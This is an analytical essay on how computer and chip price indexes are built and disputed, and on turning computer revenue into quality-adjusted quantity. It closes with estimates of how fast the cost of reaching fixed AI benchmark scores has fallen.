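The Bureau of Economic Analysis' price index for all computers, *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)*, fell from 41,957 in 1978 to 100 in 2017. That is a 420-fold fall in 39 years, or 14.3 percent a year. At 20 percent a year the fall would have been about 6,000-fold, and at 30 percent more than a million-fold. Deflating four decades of computer sales by the rule of thumb of 20 to 30 percent a year therefore gives a quantity at least 14 times larger than the official index implies.

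| Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|
| 1978–85 | −15.8% |
| 1985–90 | −11.3% |
| 1990–95 | −15.8% |
| 1995–2000 | −25.7% |
| 2000–05 | −15.5% |
| 2005–10 | −12.6% |
| 2010–15 | −5.5% |
| 2015–20 | −3.0% |
| 2020–25 | +1.0% |

The index fell by 20 to 30 percent in only seven of the 47 years to 2025, and five of those were 1995 to 1999. Much of the best-known research on computer prices comes from the 1990s, which may be why people often treat that decade's rates as normal.

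Computer prices fell much more slowly in the late 1980s than in the late 1990s. A related price index, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)*, includes imports and excludes exports. It fell by about 7 percent in both 1988 and 1989, compared with 25 to 28 percent a year in the late 1990s.

The official index shows slower price declines than the academic studies even when both cover the same years. From 1982 to 1989 the official index fell by 13.9 percent a year, while Landefeld and Grimm report that Berndt and Griliches found declines of 23 to 25 percent for personal computers. From 1989 to 1992 the index fell by 13.4 percent a year, less than half the rate that Berndt and colleagues found for desktops. From 1994 to 1999 it fell by 26 percent a year, compared with 39 percent in Berndt and Rappaport's study.

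Published rates of decline differ partly because they cover different equipment. BEA's index for personal computers fell by 33.3 percent a year from 1995 to 1999, while its index for business investment in all computers and peripheral equipment fell by 24.2 percent a year. The second figure is the "24 percent" that people often quote for the late 1990s. Neither is wrong, but they apply to different revenue series.

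Byrne and Eugenio Pinto, both economists at the Federal Reserve, have argued that the near-standstill in prices since 2010 is partly an illusion caused by the move of production overseas. American statisticians collect prices and specifications directly from domestic manufacturers, but their import data often lack good information about specifications. Unrecorded improvements would make the slowdown look worse than it was, but prices may still have fallen more slowly than before.

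The index has roughly leveled off in the latest years. Prices for domestic purchasers rose by about 2 percent in both 2021 and 2022, fell by 1 to 2 percent in each of the next two years, and rose by 0.2 percent in 2025. Both series end in 2025, so they don't capture any effect of the 2026 memory chip shortage.

### Moore's Law and the price of memory

The figure of 20 to 30 percent is better supported in chip manufacturing, where it follows from simple arithmetic that Flamm (2020) sets out in *Measuring Moore's Law*. Moore's Law is the industry's name for the regular shrinking of electronic circuits, after a 1965 prediction by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. Each new generation of manufacturing technology made the smallest feature on a chip 30 percent narrower. A feature 30 percent smaller in both directions takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice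 as many transistors fit on the same piece of silicon. For decades the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, largely because manufacturers kept moving to bigger wafers.

The cost of a transistor halved with each generation of chip manufacturing technology. Until the mid-1990s a generation took about three years, so the cost fell 21 percent a year. The interval then shortened to two years, and the annual decline rose to 29 percent. Flamm treats this range as the minimum rate of decline for chip prices in a competitive market, because better designs and faster circuits reduced quality-adjusted prices further.

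Quality-adjusted prices are relatively easy to measure for memory chips, because one manufacturer's chip is much like another's and quality can be measured in bits. Flamm's price index for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, fell by more than 43 percent a year from 1974 to 1985. The decline slowed to 25 percent a year in the late 1980s and 17 percent in the early 1990s, when trade disputes between the United States and Asian producers disrupted the market. It then sped up to 46 percent a year from 1995 to 1999.

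Memory chip prices fell more slowly or stopped falling after 2011. In South Korea, which makes most of the world's DRAM, export prices for DRAM fell by 38 percent a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose by 2 percent a year between 2011 and 2016. The annual decline in Japan's memory chip index slowed from 29 to 14 percent over the same periods. Disputes about how to value a processor's features can't explain this slowdown, because it occurred in memory chips. A few large firms had come to dominate the DRAM market by then, so weaker competition may have contributed alongside slower technical progress.

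### The microprocessor dispute

Microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, are the subject of a sharper disagreement. The official index, part of the Producer Price Index, fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that the slowdown is mostly a measurement error. Their preferred hedonic index fell by 42 percent a year in both periods. (An earlier draft put the two rates at 8 and 43 percent for 2008 to 2013.)

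Intel, the dominant producer, cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of the chip's release. It did the same for about 60 percent of the chips it introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. The official index uses matched models, so it flattened out as these cuts became less common. Meanwhile, the list prices of newly introduced chips were still falling by 11 percent a year before any adjustment for quality. Because the new chips were also better than the old ones, their quality-adjusted prices must have been falling faster than 11 percent.

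Byrne and colleagues measured quality with scores from SPEC, a nonprofit that times how fast computers run a set of standard programs. They used only the prices from each chip's first year on sale because they distrusted later list prices. Intel may have given large customers growing discounts on older chips without changing the list prices. Or customers may have paid the list prices, in which case few would have kept buying old chips. Either way, an index that gave old and new chips equal weight would fall too slowly.

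Both choices matter a great deal after 2004, as their other results show:

| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, first-year prices (preferred) | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Technical features, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

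For the last period, using all prices instead of first-year prices lowers the estimated price decline from 42 to 27 percent. Replacing SPEC scores with technical features, such as clock speed and the number of processing cores, lowers it to 14 percent. Byrne and colleagues reject the technical-features version because clock speed stopped rising around 2004, when faster chips began to overheat. Intel instead improved performance by putting several cores on a chip and redesigning them. A regression that relies heavily on clock speed would miss much of that improvement.

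Flamm reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same price lists. He used every listed price for Intel's desktop chips and more of their features, including memory bandwidth, power consumption and basic design. His index fell by about 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, then by 10 percent until the start of 2006. It fell by 35 percent a year over the next three years, when Intel replaced much of its range, and by only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

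Flamm suspects that Byrne and colleagues left out variables that affect price. A performance score may capture what buyers want from a chip, but features such as power consumption and on-chip memory size also affect its price because they change what it costs to make. Flamm simulated a market in which the quality-adjusted price fell by $10, and a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. He designed the market to show that the error can be large, so real errors could be smaller.

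A 2017 study by Sawyer and So, which Flamm describes, provides more direct evidence. They reproduced the rapid price decline using SPEC scores and first-year prices. When they added technical features to the same regression, the estimated decline became much smaller, and statistical tests strongly favored keeping those features. They also noted that Intel's chips usually sell most after their first year. First-year prices may therefore give too much weight to the chips that the fewest people were buying.

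Byrne and colleagues had tried a similar combination of SPEC scores and technical features, and found the results hard to interpret because the features largely determine the score. In about half of their regressions, the score no longer had a clear effect on price. This difficulty isn't a reason to prefer the score to the features. Their regressions on SPEC scores alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in chip prices, while those on technical features explained more than 70 percent.

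The two sides also disagree about whether list prices can be trusted. Flamm compared Intel's list prices with what internet retailers charged for 163 chips between 2000 and 2010. If Intel had begun secretly discounting older chips after 2006, he reasoned, retail prices should have started to drop further below list prices as chips aged. He found no such change. But his retail data end in 2010, just before list prices became almost completely rigid, and the largest buyers, computer makers such as Dell, bought directly from Intel. Investigations by competition authorities revealed large rebates that never appeared on any public list. Nobody outside Intel has the transaction prices that would settle the question.

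A cruder calculation, without regressions, divides the change in list prices by the change in performance. Byrne and colleagues report that average SPEC scores for new chips rose by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, on the version of the test that makes fuller use of multiple cores. List prices of new chips fell by 11 percent a year, so the price per unit of performance fell by about 31 percent a year (0.89 ÷ 1.29 = 0.69). On the version that runs one task at a time, Flamm finds gains of only 17 to 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, which would make the decline 24 to 29 percent a year.

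The preferred index fell faster than any of these because it gives more weight to speed. In its later regressions, a chip that scored 10 percent higher typically sold for about 28 percent more, so the index treats a gain in performance as a proportionally larger gain in quality. This is correct if buyers paid the higher prices for speed alone, but if they were also paying for other features that fast chips tended to have, the index attributes the value of those features to speed and falls too quickly.

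The official index was therefore very probably too flat after 2009, since new chips were cheaper and faster. The case that prices kept falling 42 percent a year is much weaker. All the estimates show performance improving more slowly than before. Flamm puts the gains at around 60 percent a year in the late 1990s and about 33 percent from 2000 to 2004. A study of laptop chips by Sophie Sun, which Byrne and colleagues cite, found that prices fell 20 to 30 percent a year over about a decade, with some slowing after 2010. Annual price declines of roughly 15 to 30 percent in the early 2010s fit most of this evidence, although Flamm's own index shows a much slower decline.

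### Costs and markups

Flamm supports his case with evidence on what chips cost to make, including two conflicting accounts that Intel gave investors. In 2012 Intel showed the cost of a transistor falling by about 30 percent a year in the early 2000s and by 18 percent a year after 2007. In 2015 it showed declines of only 12 to 18 percent for the whole of the earlier period, speeding up to 19 percent with its newest technology. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from using the transistors on actual chips to using a theoretical density.

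Delays also slowed the fall in costs. Intel had expected to ship its next generation in 2017, with costs falling by 21 percent a year. It shipped in 2019 instead, and the same total saving spread over the longer interval comes to less than 10 percent a year. Other chip companies complained that their cost per transistor had stopped falling or even risen, and in 2018 the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries stopped trying to develop the next generation.

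This is strong evidence that manufacturing progress slowed, particularly after 2014, but weaker evidence about prices, because sellers do not always pass on changes in costs. Ana Aizcorbe found in a 2006 study that shrinking markups over production costs accounted for part of the rapid fall in chip prices in the 1990s.

Suppose that the cost of a chip of given quality falls by 25 percent a year. If the seller charges three times the cost at the start and twice the cost five years later, the price falls by 31 percent a year. If the markup then climbs back to three times the cost over the next five years, the price falls by 19 percent a year. Someone who looked only at prices would wrongly conclude that technical progress had slowed sharply.

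Something like the second half of that example may have happened after 2010. Flamm reports that Intel set out to raise its profit margins around then, partly through higher average prices, and that its main rival, AMD, had become a much weaker competitor. He accepts that prices may have fallen slowly because innovation slowed, because chipmakers stopped passing cost savings on to customers, or both.

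The reason for a price fall does not affect how revenue is converted into quantity. If the price of a chip halves, the same spending buys twice as many, whether Intel lowered its manufacturing costs or its markup. The reason does matter when projecting the trend, because manufacturing costs can keep falling as long as engineers find improvements, but a markup can shrink only until the price reaches the cost of production.

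## Turning computer revenue into computing delivered

Final sales of computers in the US national accounts grew about sevenfold, from $11.7 billion in 1978 to $84.2 billion in 2017, more slowly than the economy as a whole. The official price index for these sales fell 420-fold over the same period, so the quantity of computing sold, adjusted for quality, grew about 3,000-fold.

### The division, decade by decade

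The revenue figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product* tables. They cover the same sales as the price index, so the calculation takes three lines:

revenue growth factor = 84.222 ÷ 11.749 = 7.17

price growth factor = 100 ÷ 41,957 = 0.00238

quantity growth factor = 7.17 ÷ 0.00238 = about 3,000

Most of that growth comes from the fall in price. The quantity would still have risen 420-fold if revenue had stayed flat from 1978 to 2017, and 210-fold if revenue had halved. Sales were nearly the same in 2017 ($84.2 billion) as in 1996 ($84.8 billion), but the quantity grew 21-fold over that period.

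| Period | Revenue multiplied by | Price divided by | Quantity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–80 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 1980–90 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| 1990–2000 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 21.8 |
| 2000–10 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 2010–20 | 1.29 | 1.55 | 2.0 |
| 2020–25 | 1.42 | 0.95 | 1.36 |

The quantity of computing delivered grew twice as much in the 1990s as in the 1980s, although revenue grew slightly more in the 1980s. In the decade after 2000, revenue fell 27 percent while the quantity more than tripled. Since 2020 the quality-adjusted price index has risen 5 percent, so revenue slightly overstates the growth in quantity.

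The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that in 2006 computer revenue rose 7.2 percent and the price fell 15.4 percent. Dividing 1.072 by 0.846 gives growth in computing delivered of about 26.7 percent, close to the 26.6 percent in the agency's *Real Gross Domestic Product* series.

### Whose computers the series counts

"Final sales" here means spending on computers by consumers, businesses and government, plus exports and minus imports, as the components in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Table 9.2U. Final Sales of Domestic Computers* show. The series therefore follows American production. When an American company buys a server built in Taiwan, its spending and the import cancel out.

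Anyone using final sales of computers to track how much computing Americans were buying would have missed the recent boom. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, American businesses raised their investment in computers from an annual rate of $223 billion to $384 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series. Final sales slipped from $123 billion to $122 billion over the same period. Imports, minus the other components of final sales, must therefore have grown by about as much as investment did.

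Business investment is the better series for that purpose, but it has to be deflated with its own price index. Business spending on computing rose 14-fold from 1978 to 2017, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* fell 130-fold, so the quantity grew about 1,800-fold. Using the final-sales index instead would give about 5,900-fold growth, more than three times too much. The investment series also goes back further. From 1960 to 2025, spending rose 1,400-fold, from $192 million to $271 billion, and the price fell about 6,200-fold, which implies that the quantity of computing businesses bought each year grew nearly nine-million-fold.

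### Counting computations instead

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured the cost of calculation itself instead of using price indexes for computers. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of speed is that of a person with a pencil who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He estimated the cost of owning and running each machine, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and divided that by the machine's speed.

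Nordhaus measured the speed of early devices mostly by how fast they could add. For later ones he used formulas that included memory and word length, and then modern benchmark tests, linking each measure to the next. Errors could build up along such a chain, so he had a colleague check the result by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person in the direct test and 410 billion times as fast according to the linked index, which is very close agreement over such a wide range.

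The median cost of a computation fell by a factor of about four million between the 1970s and the years 2000 to 2006, after general inflation. For 1990 to 2002 Nordhaus puts the decline at 57.5 percent a year in logs, or nearly 1,000-fold over the 12 years. General prices rose by about a quarter in that time, so in ordinary dollars the fall was about 780-fold. Here is what that does to the same revenue:

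| 1990–2002 | Price divided by | Quantity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue alone | 1 | 1.6 |
| Official index | 16 | 25 |
| Cost per computation | about 780 | about 1,200 |

The figure in the bottom row is nearly 50 times the one above it, and Nordhaus offers two explanations. One is that official statisticians priced a computer's components and features rather than its performance. The regression BLS designed for desktops in 1999 included clock speed, memory and disk size, but no test of how fast the machine ran programs.

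Much of a computer's price also pays for things other than computation. In late 2005 Intel charged $218 for a Pentium 4 processor, and the Dell desktop that contained it cost $809. The remaining $591 paid for the disk drive, ports, software, case and assembly. Nordhaus allowed for this by assuming that computation made up all of a 1965 minicomputer's price but only a quarter of a 2005 desktop's. This raised his estimate of the annual decline in the price of computation from 45 to 48 percent, which is a small change compared with a 50-fold gap.

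But the ancillary parts have a larger effect on a price index than that adjustment suggests. Suppose buyers always spend a quarter of their money on computation, whose price falls by 45 percent a year, and the rest on parts whose price never changes. A correctly built index for the whole machine then falls by only about 14 percent a year (0.55 to the power 0.25 is 0.86). This smaller decline is accurate, because most of the product has not become cheaper.

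Buyers may also value speed less than proportionally. A count of computations treats a machine that is twice as fast as twice as much product. A hedonic index uses the market price of the extra speed, and if the faster machine sells for 1.6 times as much, it counts as 1.6 times the product. (For some processors the premium has been more than proportional, which pushes the index the other way.)

The 1,200-fold figure therefore measures arithmetic. It suits a weather service that runs the same model on ever more machines, or anyone else who buys calculation in bulk, but it is a poor measure of how much more an office worker got from computers. The gain was smaller even on WorldBench, a magazine's speed test of personal computers, which Nordhaus compared with his own measure for 1992 to 2002. Performance per dollar grew by 52 percent a year in logs on WorldBench and by 62 percent on his measure,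 or about 180-fold and 490-fold over the decade.

He argues that his series, if anything, understates the fall, because today's machines perform tasks that were impossible at any price a century ago. That is a fair point, but it concerns the problem of new products rather than the cost of a standard computation.

The raw measure also differs from the official index in recent years. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which took new types of chip and cloud computing into account, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. The official index had almost stopped falling by then, so the last two rows of the decade table probably understate the growth in the quantity of computation.

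### Hardware that waits for software

Feenstra and Knittel (2009) argue in *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* that the official index fell too fast. A regression values memory at what buyers pay for it. But buyers keep a computer for years, so they may pay for memory that today's programs can't use because they expect future programs to need it, which the paper calls "overbuying".

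The unchanged price of Holdway's desktop counted as a 3.6 percent fall because its memory had doubled. If no current program uses more than the original 32 megabytes, the buyer gets the same service this year for the same money. In that case, the price of computing services has not fallen. Feenstra and Knittel define this price as the price of the machine divided by the services it yields with a given level of software.

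Feenstra and Knittel tested the idea on desktop prices from August 1997 to September 2001 and on records of every personal computer that the University of California, Davis, bought over roughly the same period. Regressions on the desktop prices gave the market price of each feature, and the purchase records showed which combinations of features people chose at those prices. They used these choices to estimate how much service users got from a given machine and generation of software.

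Before 2000, an index built with BLS methods generally fell faster than the price of computing services. Its decline then slowed, and by the end of 2001 the two roughly matched. A version that valued the machines based on future software fell faster than either, because Microsoft was about to release versions of Windows that needed much more powerful hardware.

The evidence covers four years and one university, so it can't support a correction to the whole series. But it does suggest that in the late 1990s, when the official index fell fastest, it also most overstated what users received at the time. Some of that overstatement is temporary, since idle memory becomes useful once the new software arrives. It is permanent if the new software needs twice the memory to do the same job.

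### Why real quantities don't add up

National accountants often express a real quantity in chained dollars. They take spending in a base year, here 2017, and scale it by the quantity index to get figures for other years. Although these figures are in dollars, it is generally a mistake to add them to other items or divide them by GDP. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) reports that such mistakes had become very common within a few years of the figures' introduction.

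BEA publishes final sales of computers in chained 2017 dollars only from 2007. Extending the series back to 1978 gives sales of $28 million for that year, although buyers actually spent $11.7 billion. Valuing the computers of 2017 at 1978 prices gives $35 trillion, which is more than the entire American GDP of 2024. Both figures are valid for comparing quantities, but neither can be used to calculate computers' share of spending or GDP.

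The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* has an example of how chaining combines such goods. An economy spends half its money on computers and half on oranges. The quantity of computers grows by 10 percent a year and the quantity of oranges stays the same. Because computers make up half of spending, real GDP grows by about 5 percent a year.

Suppose that this economy begins with $50 of each good and that the price of computers falls just fast enough to keep spending evenly divided. After 20 years there are 6.7 times as many computers, worth $336 in first-year dollars, and still $50 worth of oranges. Chained GDP has grown from $100 to only about $260. Dividing the $336 of computers by chained GDP would wrongly put their share of the economy at 130 percent, when they still account for half of spending.

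The safe way to estimate computers' contribution to GDP growth is to multiply their share of current-dollar GDP by the growth rate of their quantity index. In the late 1990s, business spending on computers was a little under 1 percent of GDP and its quantity was growing by about 44 percent a year, which gives a contribution of about 0.4 percentage points a year. Landefeld and Grimm report 0.37 points a year for 1995 to 1999, up from 0.16 points for 1973 to 1995.

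In current dollars, final sales of computers were about 0.5 percent of GDP in both 1978 and 2024, although quantity increased 5,200-fold between those years.

### How strongly demand responded

A constant share of spending is what one would expect if the price elasticity of demand were one and demand otherwise grew in step with national income. The share did not stay constant in between, however. Business investment in computers tripled as a share of GDP from 1978 to 2000, from about 0.3 to 1.0 percent, while its price fell 41-fold. With a constant elasticity *e*, the share is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − *e*, so

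*e* = 1 + ln(3.1) ÷ ln(41) = about 1.3

From 2000 to 2017 the price fell by a further factor of 3.2, but the share dropped by almost half, to 0.54 percent. The same formula gives an elasticity of about 0.5. Measuring the price of computers relative to prices in general changes the two estimates to about 1.25 and 0.6.

These figures are rough because they attribute every change in the share to price. In the earlier period businesses were still learning what they could use computers for, which would have raised spending even at constant prices, so 1.3 is probably too high. In the later period they were moving work to rented computers in data centers, and most could put off replacing a machine they already owned. The method doesn't work for the years since 2017. The price index rose by 4 percent between then and 2025 while investment more than doubled, an increase that a rush to build AI data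 centers can explain but a response to price cannot.

The evidence fits a long-run price elasticity of demand of around one, higher while new uses were appearing and lower once the market had matured. With an elasticity so close to one, the fall in price had little effect on computer revenue.

### The value of the last computation

Nordhaus warns economists against dismissing revenue as the wrong measure and judging the importance of computers by the 3,000-fold figure instead. He estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005, but people did not become a trillion times better off.

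Nordhaus's explanation is that people keep buying computation until another unit is worth no more to them than it costs. When the price falls to a thousandth of its old level, they start using computers for jobs worth a thousandth as much. They check spelling as they type, animate a menu, or leave the machine idling overnight. He thinks that as the cost of computing fell, the value of the last unit people bought probably fell by a similar proportion.

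Revenue is then the right weight for measuring how much buyers gain from a small price cut. If buyers spend $100 billion a year on computers and the price falls by 1 percent, they save about $1 billion on what they were already buying. The extra units they now buy add almost nothing to that gain, because those units are worth barely more to them than their price. A 1 percent price cut in an industry with a tenth of the revenue is worth a tenth as much, however fast its quantity is growing.

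Nordhaus applies the same reasoning to history. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so the same rate of progress would have contributed over 20 times as much to the economy in 2000 as in 1945. The cost of computing began to plunge in the 1940s, but by this argument the effect on the economy as a whole would have been barely noticeable until the end of the century.

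The argument is sound for each small step, and a price that falls 420-fold takes a great many steps. Each one brings a saving that buyers keep in every later year, and none of these savings appears in the final year's revenue. Suppose that spending stays at $100 billion throughout and that the falling price is the only reason buyers purchase more. Adding up the small savings gives

$100 billion × ln(420) = about $600 billion a year

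By the end, buyers are better off by six times what they spend. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. Most of it comes from the jobs the first computers did, such as payrolls and censuses. Customers willingly paid the original price for those jobs, which now cost next to nothing.

A gain of six times revenue is still far below the $42 trillion obtained by valuing all the new computing at its original price. The multiple depends on the elasticity of demand. For the same price fall, the gain is 2.8 times current spending at an elasticity of 1.3 and 39 times at 0.5. Revenue understates the gain most when demand responds weakly to price, because spending then falls as the benefits grow.

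Published estimates of the surplus are at the lower end of this range. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (Erik Brynjolfsson, 1996) estimated the area under the US demand curve for information technology and found a net benefit of roughly $50 billion to $70 billion in 1987. It concluded that the investments produced about three times their cost in value for consumers. *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* (Jeremy Greenwood and Karen Kopecky, 2013) put the gain from the arrival of personal computers at 2 to 3 percent of all consumer spending.

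Such estimates are sensitive to the shape of the demand curve at the very high prices that prevailed before most people bought a computer, where nobody has data. Greenwood and Kopecky assume that demand reaches zero at some finite price, which caps the surplus. A different assumption would change their figure, but only an extreme one would bring the benefit near the growth in quantity.

### More computing or more people with computers

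None of these figures measures how many people use computers. The US Census Bureau has asked households since 1984 whether they have one, and its early surveys can be compared with revenue and quantity.

| Year | Final sales | Quantity (1984 = 1) | Households with a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $43 billion | 1 | 8% |
| 1989 | $56 billion | 2.5 | 15% |
| 1997 | $94 billion | 22 | 37% |
| 2000 | $110 billion | 58 | 51% |
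| 2003 | $85 billion | 80 | 62% |

Between 1984 and 2003, computer revenue doubled, the share of households with a computer rose seven- to eightfold, and the quality-adjusted quantity of computers sold rose 80-fold. These figures don't cover the same buyers, since final sales include businesses, government and exports, but the differences in growth are too large for that to matter much. Revenue understated the spread of computers, and quantity overstated it about tenfold. Most of the growth in quantity came from better machines and more computing per owner.

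Using revenue to measure adoption could even get the direction of change wrong. Between 2000 and 2003, when the dot-com boom collapsed, computer revenue fell by 23 percent while the share of American households with a computer rose by 11 percentage points.

Sales also differ from use because computers last for years. Byrne, Dunn and Pinto (2016), in *Time Variation in Rates of Depreciation and Price Change for Personal Computers*, studied three decades of secondhand prices and found that computers have lost value more slowly since the mid-2000s, as prices for new ones fell less quickly. They note that the official accounts still use the fast depreciation rates of the 1990s, so the measured stock shrinks even if people still have the machines. A household that replaces its laptop every six years instead of every four buys a third fewer laptops but always has one.

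## The price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance

Nordhaus tracked the cost of a fixed amount of arithmetic. Similarly, researchers who study AI prices have mostly chosen a test score and tracked its threshold price, the lowest cost at which any model on sale reaches that score. Estimates of how fast threshold prices fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The range is wide partly because some scores have become cheaper to reach much faster than others, but the estimates also depend heavily on what researchers count as cost and how they fit the trend.

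### Six prices and a trend line

To estimate a trend, a researcher picks a benchmark and a score, lists the models that have reached that score, and keeps each one that was cheaper than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. The slope gives the log rate of decline.

Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks in March 2025, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. One was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33 percent on it in March 2023, and these models successively lowered the price of doing at least as well:

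| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Fitting a line to the logs of these six prices gives a fall of about 40-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI published. Nearly all of the fall came in the six months to May 2024, so the trend was not smooth. Guessing earns 25 percent on average because each exam question has four possible answers, and GPT-4's level was not a demanding standard.

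The same six prices can also give slower rates of decline. The fitted line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's. Comparing the two actual prices gives a 27-fold annual fall. The trend also has no data points for periods when no cheaper model was released. By February 2025, the last month in the data, no model had undercut Phi 4's price of 12 cents, and measuring to that date gives a 21-fold annual fall.

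The choice of fitted line matters even more when the points are widely scattered. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted data from a programming benchmark, Aider Polyglot, in three ways. Ordinary regression, which treats the scatter as errors in cost, gave a halving time of 2.4 months. Treating the scatter as errors in the date gave 1.0 months, and a compromise between the two gave 1.4 months. These halving times imply annual cost falls of about 31-fold, 3,200-fold and 365-fold, respectively.

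Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slowest, from $2 to 7 cents in 19 months. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. The 900-fold figure assumes that this 62-fold drop, measured across four models, would continue at the same pace for a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would persist.

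### Price per token and cost per question

Most of the models in that study answered more or less immediately. Reasoning models, which first write out a long chain of intermediate steps, became common only as the study ended. Those steps add tokens to each answer, so the price per token is a poor guide to what an answer costs.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens to answer an exam question, so each answer costs half a cent. A newer model reaches the same score at $1 per million tokens but uses 5,000 tokens per question. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but an answer still costs half a cent. If the newer model instead used fewer tokens than the old one, the fall in the price per token would understate the fall in the cost of an answer.

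Reasoning models tend to do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The same model can therefore set the threshold price for several scores, depending on how long the user lets it work.

### Taking out competition and cheaper chips

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest prices on archived web pages of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

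Their main estimate comes from one regression for each benchmark, rather than a separate trend for each score:

log cost = constant + coefficient × score + trend × time

The score enters the regression as the log of the odds of a right answer, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than a rise from 50 to 55. The regression was run first on "frontier" models, those for which no earlier model had both a higher score and a lower cost, and then on wider and narrower groups.

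| Times cheaper per year | Frontier models | Open-weight frontier models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | No estimate | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond is 2.4 to 11.5. The software estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 includes factors below 1, which would mean that prices rose.

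They give three reasons for finding slower declines than Epoch AI did. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start a year later and so exclude the first rapid price cuts, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

The second column covers only open-weight models, which Gundlach and colleagues use to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On AIME, prices fell 11.7-fold a year among all frontier models and 4.7-fold among open ones, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins on proprietary models. On GPQA Diamond, the difference is small. An earlier analysis, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, also found significantly smaller price falls for open models.

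They then divided the open-weight rates by the rate at which chips were getting cheaper. They took this to be 30 percent a year, which makes computing 1.43 times cheaper annually, and 4.6 and 4.7 divided by 1.43 leave 3.2 and 3.3. This is the "about 3 times a year" that they attribute to better algorithms. (The chip study they cite is called *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. If performance per dollar rises 30 percent, computing gets only 1.3 times cheaper, and the algorithms' share goes up to about 3.5.)

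The threefold figure is what remains after the two adjustments, so it includes everything they did not remove. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include better training data and small models that learn from the outputs of large ones. But the figure would also include any cuts that companies hosting open models made to their margins over those 19 months. Its intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 or 8.

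Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. They attribute this to higher scores requiring more inference, by enough to outweigh its falling price. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. A customer who always buys the best model may therefore see no fall in price.

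### Thirteen times a year

In *The plunging price of thought*, the most recent of these studies, Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured how the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has changed since 2023. They counted the cost of completing the questions, and compared reasoning settings and token limits as well as models. Their study is the source of the 13-fold annual fall, or 47 percent a quarter, that Roodman and Bye reported.

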